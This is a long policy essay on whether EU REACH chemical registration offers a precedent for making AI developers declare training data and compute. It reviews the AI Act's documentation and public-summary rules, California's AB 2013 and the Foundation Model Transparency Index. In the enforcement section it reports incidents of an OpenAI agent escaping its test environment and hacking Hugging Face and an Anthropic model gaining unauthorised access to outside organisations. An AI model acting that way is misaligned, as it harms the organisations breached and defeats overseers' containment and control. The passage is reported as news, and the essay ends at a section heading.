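# EU chemical registration (REACH) as a model for requiring AI developers to declare their training data and compute

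## What REACH requires, and the argument for applying it to AI

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's general law on chemicals. The law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), took seven years to pass and came into force on 1 June 2007. Companies that make chemicals in the EU or import them must file information about those chemicals with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), a public body in Helsinki.

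Since 2020 a few writers on AI governance have pointed to this duty as a precedent. If a company has to give a regulator a file on a solvent before selling it, perhaps a company that sells access to a large AI model should have to declare what data and how much computing went into it. Whether the precedent supports that demand depends on what REACH requires, which is less than its reputation suggests in some ways and a good deal more in others.

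### No data, no market

Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make a substance in the EU or put it on the market there until they have registered it. Under Article 6, the duty to register starts at one tonne a year, counted separately for each manufacturer or importer. Ten importers who each bring in 900 kilograms of the same solvent a year therefore have nothing to register, though nine tonnes of it enter the EU. A manufacturer outside the EU cannot register. Its importers must do so, or it can appoint an "only representative" inside the EU to register for them. Medicines, food and radioactive materials are exempt because other laws cover them, and waste is exempt to avoid discouraging recycling.

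According to ECHA, the maker or importer of a substance assesses its hazards and potential risks, defines the conditions of safe use and documents the results in a registration dossier. Under Article 10, the dossier identifies the registrant and the substance, describes how the company makes it and what people use it for, and states its hazard classification. It also contains guidance on safe use and summaries of studies on the substance's physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects. The number of studies rises with the yearly tonnage.

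Most of the work is in the hazard studies. If the data do not exist, the registrant has to produce them, by new tests if necessary, and may test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. Companies registering the same substance normally file the hazard studies jointly to save money and reduce animal testing. A lead registrant submits them for the group, and each company then files its own identity, quantities and uses.

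Before REACH, public authorities were responsible for much of this work. Companies had to notify authorities of substances that were new to the market after 1981, but the 100,106 already in use could stay on sale. According to the European Commission, little safety information existed for 99 per cent of these older chemicals. An authority that wanted to act against one of them had to assemble the evidence itself.

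REACH reversed that. In Article 1, the European Union makes manufacturers, importers and "downstream users" (firms that use a chemical in their own work) responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm people or the environment. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, it explains that companies should generate the data, use them to assess the risks, and submit a dossier so that authorities can see that they have met these obligations. Cyprus's Ministry of Labour writes that "REACH places the burden of proof on the companies". To meet that burden, a registrant must supply evidence and a reasoned account of safe use, but it does not need an official verdict of "safe" before sales begin.

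Companies could not register everything at once. By December 2008 they had pre-registered about 143,000 substances, which bought them time to prepare full dossiers. The deadlines then came in three steps:

| Deadline | Substances due, by yearly quantity per company |
|---|---|
| End of November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more, and some of the most hazardous substances at lower quantities |
| End of May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
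| 31 May 2018 | One tonne or more |

Eleven years passed between REACH's entry into force and the last deadline for substances already on the market. New substances got no grace period. Anyone who proposes a similar duty for AI has to decide how to treat models already in use. REACH phased in existing substances slowly, starting with those in the largest volumes.

### Substances, not recipes

Under REACH, "registration is by substance, not product," as the UK's Chemical Industries Association puts it, so companies don't have to report everything their products contain. Article 3 defines a substance, such as acetone, as a chemical element or compound in its manufactured form, together with its impurities and any additive that keeps it stable. Companies do not register mixtures such as paint, which the law defines as two or more substances together.

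A paint company in Germany that buys its pigments and solvents from suppliers in the EU registers nothing when it blends them, because the suppliers have already registered the substances. But a company that imports finished paint from outside the EU must register each substance that it brings in at a tonne or more a year, adding up the amounts across all its paints. The importer registers these substances one by one and does not register the paint's recipe.

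The rule for plastics is a rare case in which REACH requires registration of what went into a product instead of the product itself. Polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, are exempt, but monomers, the small molecules used to build them, are not. A polymer's maker or importer must register any monomer that no supplier has registered if it makes up at least 2 per cent of the polymer by weight and its quantity reaches a tonne a year.

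REACH defines an article as an object whose shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition does, such as a chair or a telephone. Makers and importers of articles have to register a substance in them only if it is meant to be released in normal use, like the perfume in a scented eraser, and only above a tonne a year. ECHA can also require registration if it suspects that a substance is escaping from an article and presents a risk.

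A stricter rule covers substances of very high concern, which are officially listed for serious hazards such as causing cancer. The list had 253 entries in February 2026. A producer or importer must notify ECHA when such a substance makes up more than 0.1 per cent of an article by weight and totals more than a tonne a year across all the company's articles of that kind. For example, ten grams in a two-kilogram object exceeds the first threshold, but the company would exceed the second only if it produced or imported more than 100,000 of those objects in a year.

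The notification is short and covers the company, the substance and its classification, its use in the article, and a tonnage range such as 1 to 10 tonnes. Companies need not send one if they can rule out exposure, or if someone has already registered the substance for that use. Separately, suppliers must pass information about these substances down the supply chain, and retailers must answer consumers' questions about them within 45 days.

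The nearest thing in REACH to an ingredients list for finished goods ("articles") covers a few hundred listed substances above a set concentration. The comparison with AI is complicated because a model could correspond to either a substance or an article. If the model is the substance, its developer would have to identify it, describe its production and, above all, file test results on what it can do. Training data would come in only as part of the description. If instead the data are the substances and the model is the article, most of the duty falls on whoever supplies the data, and the developer is responsible mainly for listed dangerous material above some threshold. Neither reading would require the developer to list everything that went into a model. Anyone who wants that requirement has to argue for it on other grounds, with REACH as partial support.

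### Registration, approval and labelling

People more often propose drug licensing as a model for AI. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and several licensing proposals took the same approach. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define this kind of regime as approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step, such as selling it. The power to refuse approval strengthens the testing, because companies that need approval test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely.

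Under REACH, a company must submit a dossier and register a substance before selling it, but regulators do not have to approve the substance first. They examine it mostly afterwards, in a process called evaluation, when ECHA checks whether dossiers comply with the law and national authorities look more closely at substances that may present a risk.

One part of the law, authorisation, is closer to the drug model and applies to substances selected from the list of very high concern. The European Commission may authorise a use only if the company adequately controls the risks, or if the social and economic case is good enough and no suitable alternative exists. By March 2019 it had granted 185 authorisations and refused no eligible application. The remaining part, restriction, lets the EU ban or limit a substance. The four parts differ greatly in what they demand, so anyone who cites REACH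 as a model for AI needs to specify which part they mean. The proposal to have developers declare their inputs draws on registration.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation, applied without changes, would suit the most advanced AI models. The FDA regulates a definite thing, a molecule, and can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when someone retrains it or connects it to new software, so it is unclear when a changed model counts as a new product. Drug regulators also know roughly where to look for harm. Researchers have measured liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate its probability, whereas AI may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. The power to refuse approval also doesn't guarantee good information later on. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years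 companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. They add that these problems don't make approval impossible for AI, since testing methods and the industry may change.

Some of these difficulties are smaller for a registry, because an official who receives a declaration does not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or decide how much risk is acceptable. Deciding what counts as a new product is just as hard, however, because each declaration has to cover a defined product. A registry that makes no approval decision also gives up the incentive that Carpenter and Ezell regard as the core of the drug system. REACH keeps part of that incentive by withholding market access until a company submits its dossier.

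*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study in international law, takes a more demanding position. It argues for moving the burden of proof to AI developers because the party creating a danger usually holds the information about it, which is close to the reasoning behind REACH. But it also concludes that no authority should allow an AI product on the market until its possible harmful effects are fully understood. REACH sets no such condition for registering a chemical, and few chemicals could meet it.

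The label on a bottle of bleach warns the person holding the bottle, while a REACH registration dossier goes to an authority, which publishes some of it and keeps the rest confidential. A separate EU regulation from 2008 covers the classification and labelling of chemicals, though REACH registrants must include the classification and label in their dossiers. Hazard labels carry warnings and instructions, not a list of ingredients. The closest thing to a label in AI is the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model to the public. A registry and public model cards could each exist without the other.

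### What goes into an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them. The training data are all the material the model learns from at every stage, such as text, computer code, images and sound. Developers count text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) puts the training data of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, at 499 billion tokens.

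Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. McKernon and colleagues point out that these later stages can have a disproportionately large effect on a model's behaviour for the compute they use. Some training data are synthetic, meaning that another model produced them.

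Here, an *input declaration* means a developer's statement of the data and compute that went into a model, whether it is public or confidential, a single number or a long file.

### How chemicals law entered the AI debate

An early version of the comparison appeared in February 2020 on the blog of Leigh Dodds, who writes about data and how organisations share it. Dodds presents the post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), as a thought experiment and says it is not a detailed or well-researched proposal. Dodds had been reading about REACH and similar American laws, and was particularly interested in how they make companies share test results to avoid repeating animal experiments unnecessarily.

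The AI version would cover certain well-defined uses, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems with standard documentation, test them by agreed methods and share data, perhaps through an independent trust, so that each company would not have to collect its own. After some years, others might be free to reuse the trained models, much as rival manufacturers can eventually copy a medicine. Dodds raises several problems with the idea. Personal data need protection in a way that toxicity results do not, some uses of AI may need to be banned rather than registered, and sharing is only useful where companies need similar data. Dodds does not propose that developers declare a model's training data in full, and does not mention compute. The post dates from 2020 and is about AI products built for a single purpose.

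In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, published a concrete proposal for a registry of large general models. Developers would have to describe to the US government, in confidence, the size of their models, the training methods and data, and the known capabilities. They would not have to hand over the models themselves or the data files.

*AI Model Registries*, published in September 2024, is the fullest proposal of the kind to cite REACH. McKernon and colleagues give the law only one paragraph, alongside the FDA's registers, a US register of products containing nuclear material, and a US programme that tracks who holds certain dangerous biological agents. They return to it briefly when discussing confidentiality, the intended use of a product and the level of government that should run a register. They use these cases to argue that registries are ordinary,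 without claiming that a model resembles a chemical. They say governments know who makes drugs, chemicals and nuclear devices and what those products are, but know much less about the most capable "frontier" AI models.

McKernon and colleagues propose a much lighter system than REACH, in which developers would mainly report what they already know. They reject licences and mandatory standards for the registry because, they argue, methods for testing AI safety were still immature. Developers would share the results of tests they had already run, but no tests would be required. The report is not quite consistent about training data. Its summary lists "amount, type, and provenance" among the things to register, but the detailed recommendation is for developers to state the number of tokens and tick categories such as text, video or genetic data. It leaves sources and copyright status for a possible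 later stage, partly for tactical reasons. Developers guard their sources as a commercial advantage and fear lawsuits over them, so demanding detail could make the whole registry fail.

The proposal most resembles REACH in its enforcement. Developers would have to register before public release, and business customers would have to verify that the models they use are registered. These rules would keep unregistered models out of much of the market, roughly as Article 5 of REACH does with unregistered chemicals. But developers would submit far less information than a chemical dossier contains, with no newly generated hazard data and, at least at first, no exact account of where the training material came from.

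A later legal study, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), instead uses REACH to help interpret an exemption in the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts systems built and used only for "scientific research and development" but does not define the phrase. REACH is relevant because it also separates scientific research from product development. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research may run at full production scale, and a company that notifies ECHA of it gets a five-year exemption from registering the substance.

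The study draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose, and applies them to AI. Under these tests, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault so they can study it) would probably count as science, but work to make a company's next product more capable would not. The tests are carefully adapted and useful, but they address only who is exempt from the law, not what developers should declare.

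### The argument in six premises

Nobody in this small literature sets out, step by step, why REACH would justify a duty to declare training data and compute, so the argument has to be assembled. It starts from the fact that the EU requires a whole industry to identify and quantify what it sells before selling it, and that the industry still operates. It needs six premises to get from there to the conclusion that governments could reasonably require AI developers to declare their inputs.

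1. **Developers can name the inputs.** A registrant can identify most chemicals by their structure, and there are special rules for those whose composition varies. Training data need some equivalent that is more informative than "text from the internet".
2. **They can measure the inputs by a quantity that matters.** REACH uses tonnes per year. For AI the candidates are tokens and FLOP, and the question is whether either tracks anything a regulator cares about.
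3. **Knowing the inputs informs regulators about hazard.** A declaration should help them to judge what a model might do, or at least which models to examine first.
4. **A declaration stays true long enough to be useful.** Developers keep training and altering models after release, and their customers do too.
5. **Someone can check it.** A regulator needs a way to discover a false or careless declaration without having to rebuild the model.
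6. **The cost is bearable, in money and in secrecy.** This covers the work of compiling the declaration and the loss if competitors learn from it.

The objection to the analogy that an AI model's ingredients are less fixed than a chemical's combines two objections. One is that the composition of the data varies too much to name, which threatens the first premise. The other is that the model changes over time, which threatens the fourth. Answering one may not answer the other, since a developer could describe the training data perfectly on the day of release and have an outdated declaration a month later.

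The premises are also in tension. McKernon and colleagues' tick-box categories keep costs low and protect developers' secrets, but a regulator learns little from a category such as "text". A full list of sources would be more informative and easier to test against evidence, but developers would resist it much more strongly.

REACH is least helpful as a precedent on hazard. Chemical registrants establish that a substance is toxic through studies of the substance itself or its close structural relatives, not by listing the raw materials used to make it. Those studies are the most demanding part of the dossier. The nearest equivalent in AI would be tests of the finished model. Anyone arguing for declaring data and compute therefore has to show that the inputs reveal something such tests miss, or reveal it sooner or more cheaply.

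## What AI developers must already declare

Some of the requirements that writers on AI governance hope to borrow from REACH are already law. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to document the data and compute behind their general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers to publish a description of their training data. A REACH-style duty would therefore change existing rules, and the case for it depends on what those rules fail to achieve.

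### A file that stays with the developer

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, to write technical documentation and keep it current. Annex XI lists the contents. The provider must record the type and provenance of the data, how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, the number of data points, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and bias. For compute, it must record the number of operations (FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The documentation also covers the model's architecture and size, and the main design choices with the reasons for them.

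On paper, this documentation is a fairly complete declaration of inputs, but the provider keeps it. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities see it only if they request it. ECHA, by contrast, holds every registration dossier from the start, so it can compare them and pick out the ones that look wrong. This is probably the largest difference between the two systems. It may also be the easiest to remove, since the AI Act already requires most providers to write the documentation.

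A voluntary Code of Practice, released in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which lists the required items and marks whether each is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build products on the model. The Act entitles those companies to a shorter version, which covers the type and provenance of the training data but not compute or energy. Chemical suppliers pass safety information to their customers in a similar way.

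Most of these files contain no equivalent of REACH's hazard studies. The exceptions are the files for models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by their training compute. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and describe the methods and results in the file.

Providers of open-source models need not write the technical documentation, or the version for customers, if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. EU lawmakers kept the summary requirement because publishing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal what data it learned from.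 Publishing the parameters doesn't reveal the training compute either, but lawmakers did not require exempt providers to disclose it in another way.

### The public training summary

For the public summary, providers have to fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must publish it by the day the model goes on the EU market. It covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and the detail varies with the source of the data:

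| Source of the data | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kind of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider crawled | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
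| Users of the provider's products | Whether it trained on their data, which services the data came from, and the kind of content |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models produced it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned itself | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used to train the model. A provider therefore never has to name more than 33 public text datasets.

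Providers report the total size of their training data in broad bands. For text, the options are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3, at 499 billion tokens, falls into the middle band, and so would a model trained on twenty times as much text. The bands for images, audio and video are similarly broad. Providers don't have to state how much each dataset contributed, so a reader can't tell whether a named dataset supplied half the text or a small fraction of it. The template has no field for compute.

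The list of web domains is the most specific item, and the hardest to interpret. The provider must list the "top 10 % of all domain names determined by the size of the content" it scraped. This could mean that the provider ranks every domain by how much content it took from each and lists the first tenth of the names, so a company that crawled a million domains would list 100,000. It could also mean that the provider lists the largest domains until together they account for a tenth of the content, which might take only a few dozen names. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to the "top 10% of all domains", which favours the first reading. Small companies list 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, so under that reading a start-up that crawled more than 20,000 domains lists only 1,000.

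Even the longer list leaves nine in ten domains unnamed, and because domains are ranked by size, the small sites are the ones left out. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used it. The list also covers only pages that the provider crawled or had someone crawl on its behalf. A provider can therefore avoid listing domains by training on a ready-made public archive such as Common Crawl, which it reports as a public dataset without naming the domains inside it.

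The Commission designed the summary mainly for people with rights to protect, such as authors, publishers and anyone whose personal data may be in the training set. It also hopes to help researchers who study a model's risks, but the form gives them little useful information. The Commission's examples of "types of content" include "scientific text" and "source code", so a company that trained a model on every published virology paper could write only "scientific text". The part on removing harmful material covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist propaganda, and requires only a general description of the removal measures. A regulator would need the confidential file to judge a model's hazards from its inputs.

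Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary of their training data. REACH gave companies up to eleven years to register existing chemicals. The AI providers may leave gaps in the summary if they explain that the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, whereas a chemical registrant who lacks hazard data generally has to produce them.

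### A year without enforcement, then letters

The summary of training content became compulsory for new models in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. They scored the summaries against 242 criteria covering matters such as whether a reader can find the document and whether each section is clear and complete.

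Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four of the five summaries passed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Swiss AI, earned top marks throughout, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary using the template. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. This is good evidence about the paperwork but weaker evidence about the full burden of disclosure, because an open-source team that already publishes its data loses nothing by describing them.

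The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026). Under the Act, those measures can include withdrawing a model from the market. A provider that fails to publish a proper summary of its training data risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

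On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information". Those sent to providers of models with systemic risk included extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but believes it now expects providers to have their documentation drafted. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

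Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission also contacted developers that had not published a training summary. According to Euractiv, many had supplied only cursory information or none. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that too. Virkkunen did not mention training compute.

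In October the focus was on safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews story, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applies. The requests cover the same subjects Virkkunen listed in August, so these may be the same letters. On 24 November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies.

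The Office has begun to use its powers, starting with the mildest. It has pursued missing summaries, which anyone can spot by looking at a company's website, but checking whether a summary is accurate requires a different kind of work.

### California's version

California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems offered to the public since January 2022, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin. Before release, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites under twelve headings. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, how the data was cleaned and filtered, when it was collected, and synthetic data. None of the headings covers compute. The legal news service Mondaq lists exemptions for systems that serve only security, aircraft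 operation or national defence.

The first supporters of California's AB 2013 argued that Californians could not choose sensibly between AI products without knowing what data went into them, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) by Shen, Liu and colleagues. After industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators conceded by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowing general ranges in place of numbers. They never defined "high-level", and the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that they provided no compliance mechanism.

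OpenAI's disclosure is a short document that refers to public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, which acknowledges that some datasets contain personal information and may contain copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the three disclosures specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI sued to block the law, lost an initial ruling in March 2026 and has appealed.

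Anthropic's document is the best of the group. Johnston compared it with the statute item by item in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* The law requires the number of data points, but Anthropic refers only to "billions of tokens". Johnston believes the real figure is 10,000 to a million times higher, and notes that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, a technical report published with the model, for the dates of collection, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. On whether the data include aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answers that they may, to the extent that such information is present in its sources, which would be true of any dataset.

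Johnston also suspects that Anthropic had its own chatbot write the document, based on its style and the result of an AI-text detector. It matters more that the disclosure mentions only web data and data from commercial suppliers, although Anthropic also bought and scanned large numbers of printed books. The EU template would have revealed some of this because it has a separate heading for offline sources such as digitised books. Its size bands would have helped less, since a company that trained on 5 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 5 billion.

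Developers in California have a financial incentive to keep their disclosures short and vague. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce the disclosure requirement under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, and could not collect penalties. But a developer that discloses everything gives evidence to people who may sue it over copyright or privacy, and Anthropic settled one lawsuit over books in its training data for $1.5 billion.

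### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws rest on three fallacies, each of which hides a gap between what legislators want and what they get.

The *specification gap* is the gap between a law's goals and the information needed to achieve them. To find out whether a company trained on a particular novel, a novelist needs to be able to submit the text and get a yes or no. Neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act provides for this. Both require descriptions of datasets, and a description such as "books" doesn't show whether a particular novel was included. Checking that the data represent the whole population requires a large random sample or the full dataset. Shen and colleagues list such goals with the minimum disclosure each would need, and several require direct access to the data.

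The *enforcement gap* concerns the difficulty of making companies comply and checking that what they publish is true. Campaigners for AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues examine how well those labels work in the United States. In 1994, the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the US agriculture department later stopped random sampling, and the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Both agencies employ many scientists, and vitamins in food are easy to measure. By contrast, California has assigned no agency to enforce AB 2013, and a regulator cannot determine the full list of training sources by examining a finished model.

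The *impact gap* occurs when accurate information changes nothing. Ordinary customers won't read a long account of where training data came from. If they did, they would find few alternatives, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can get. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. When US law made sesame a declared allergen, more foods began to list it, since a manufacturer faces less risk from declaring sesame too often than from failing to declare it. An AI developer could likewise list thousands of sources in no useful order.

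The impact gap matters less for a REACH-style registry, because a regulator can act on the information without relying on customers to switch brands. Making the file a condition of sale would also help with enforcement, because a company could not legally sell a model without filing, though it would do less to prevent false files. The specification gap is more serious, and a registry could make it worse by collecting a lot of material for no stated purpose. Under REACH the purpose is settled, because the studies in the dossier determine the hazard classification. Nobody has yet specified what an AI regulator would decide differently on learning that 40 per cent of a model's training data was source code.

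Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that a more detailed list of contents would help much. Developers' crawlers follow rules about which pages to fetch first, and research on crawling has found that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A list of contents doesn't reveal those rules or the reasons for them. Orr wants developers to explain how and why they built their datasets. Annex XI already requires some of this, since the provider must describe its selection methods and justify its main design choices, but only in a confidential file.

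### What companies disclose when nobody compels them

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring scorecard from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and other universities, provides a baseline for what AI developers disclose. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched for public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

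Twenty of the indicators concern training data, such as its size, its languages and the top five sources of each kind. Nine concern compute, including the hardware and energy use. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with how people use the models and the effects of that use. The average total score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

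Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added new ones on how companies acquire data. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave none in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these subjects, and suggest that governments consider intervening. Orr was still relying on the 2025 results in late October 2026.

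The Index measures what the public can find out, so a company with a low score may still have an excellent Annex XI file ready for the AI Office that outsiders cannot see. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Little of the difference came from disclosures about data or compute.

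### A REACH dossier beside an AI Act file

The AI Act requires two documents, whereas REACH requires one dossier. A provider can start selling without submitting either document to a regulator, though the Commission can intervene afterwards.

| | REACH registration dossier | AI Act technical file | AI Act public training summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | ECHA | The AI Office or national authorities, if they request it | Anyone |
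| When it is due | Before the company makes or imports a tonne or more a year | Written by market release and kept current; handed over on request | By market release; by 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| What is public | Much of the hazard information and the guidance on safe use; exact tonnage normally stays confidential | Nothing, unless the provider chooses to publish | All of it |
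| How it states quantity | Tonnes per year | Number of data points, FLOP and energy use | Three broad bands for each type of data; no compute |
| Whether it includes hazard tests | Yes, and more of them at higher tonnage | Only for models with systemic risk | No |
| What happens if it is missing | The company may not make or sell the substance in the EU | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model | The same |

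## What counts as an ingredient: naming chemicals and naming datasets

The AI Act makes providers record the type and provenance of their training data, but it sets no standard way to name a dataset or to tell whether two datasets are the same. Chemicals law had to settle both questions. Officials can't use a dossier unless they know which substance it covers, and companies that make the same substance have to recognise this before they can file jointly. The rules fill more than 120 pages of ECHA's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023). (CLP is the EU's 2008 regulation on classification and labelling.)

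### How REACH identifies a substance

Section 2 of REACH's Annex VI requires a registrant to state the substance's systematic chemical name, any number it has in the standard inventories, its molecular and structural formula, and its composition, with a typical concentration and a range for each constituent. The registrant must support this with spectra, which show which molecules are present, and chromatograms, which separate a sample into its constituents and show how much there is of each. It must also describe the methods well enough for another laboratory to repeat them. The registrant may omit an item only if supplying it is technically impossible or scientifically unnecessary, and must give the reason.

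A substance takes the name of a constituent that makes up at least 80 per cent of its weight. A liquid that is 91 per cent m-xylene and 5 per cent o-xylene, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement, is named m-xylene. If several constituents each make up at least 10 per cent but less than 80, the name lists them all, so a liquid that is 50 per cent m-xylene and 45 per cent o-xylene is a "reaction mass of m-xylene and o-xylene". ECHA treats these thresholds as rules of thumb. For example, it accepts a main constituent that typically makes up 85 per cent but occasionally drops to 65, if the registrant can justify it.

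Impurities do not affect a substance's name, but the registrant should normally identify each one that reaches 1 per cent. If an impurity affects the substance's hazard classification, the registrant must identify it at any concentration.

All of these rules describe the finished substance. ECHA tells registrants to name a reaction mass after what it contains, not its starting materials. A company can switch suppliers or processes and keep its registration, provided the composition stays within the stated range. REACH's rules for ordinary chemicals therefore offer little support for requiring developers to declare what went into a model. Its rules for substances that chemists cannot fully describe are a better precedent.

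### Lavender oil and naphtha

REACH classes a substance as UVCB ("unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials") if it has too many constituents to list, constituents that nobody has identified, or a composition that varies too much to predict. Crude oil, tar, plant extracts and most enzymes are UVCB substances.

The name of a UVCB substance gives its source and then the process used to make it, as in "Lavender, Lavandula hybrida, ext., acetylated", a chemically treated extract of one lavender species. For a plant extract, the registrant gives the species, the part of the plant if it matters, and the solvent. For a fraction, such as the part of an oil that boils between two temperatures, the registrant gives the cut-off points.

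The registrant must still report the composition as far as it is known. This means naming every constituent at 10 per cent or more, any others it has identified, and anything that affects the hazard classification at any concentration. It must describe the rest in groups, with concentration ranges. The registrant also supplies a "fingerprint", such as a chromatogram, whose pattern of peaks is characteristic of the substance even if some peaks are unidentified.

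One of ECHA's worked examples is a naphtha that refineries blend into petrol. The entry names three constituents: toluene at 20 to 25 per cent, xylene at 15 to 20 and benzene, which causes cancer, at 1 to 10. Together these make up 36 to 55 per cent of the liquid. ECHA describes the rest by its source, the refinery process, the range of molecule sizes and the boiling range. Another example, a heavy gas oil, has molecules with 7 to 35 carbon atoms, and under "chemical composition" ECHA has written only "No information available". This would be a very lenient precedent for AI developers, although a real registrant would have to justify a gap like that.

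But because this lenient rule defines a substance by its source and process, a significant change in either probably creates a new substance, which needs its own registration. An extract from a different plant species, for example, is a different substance even if its chemistry is similar.

### Why plastics are exempt and their building blocks are not

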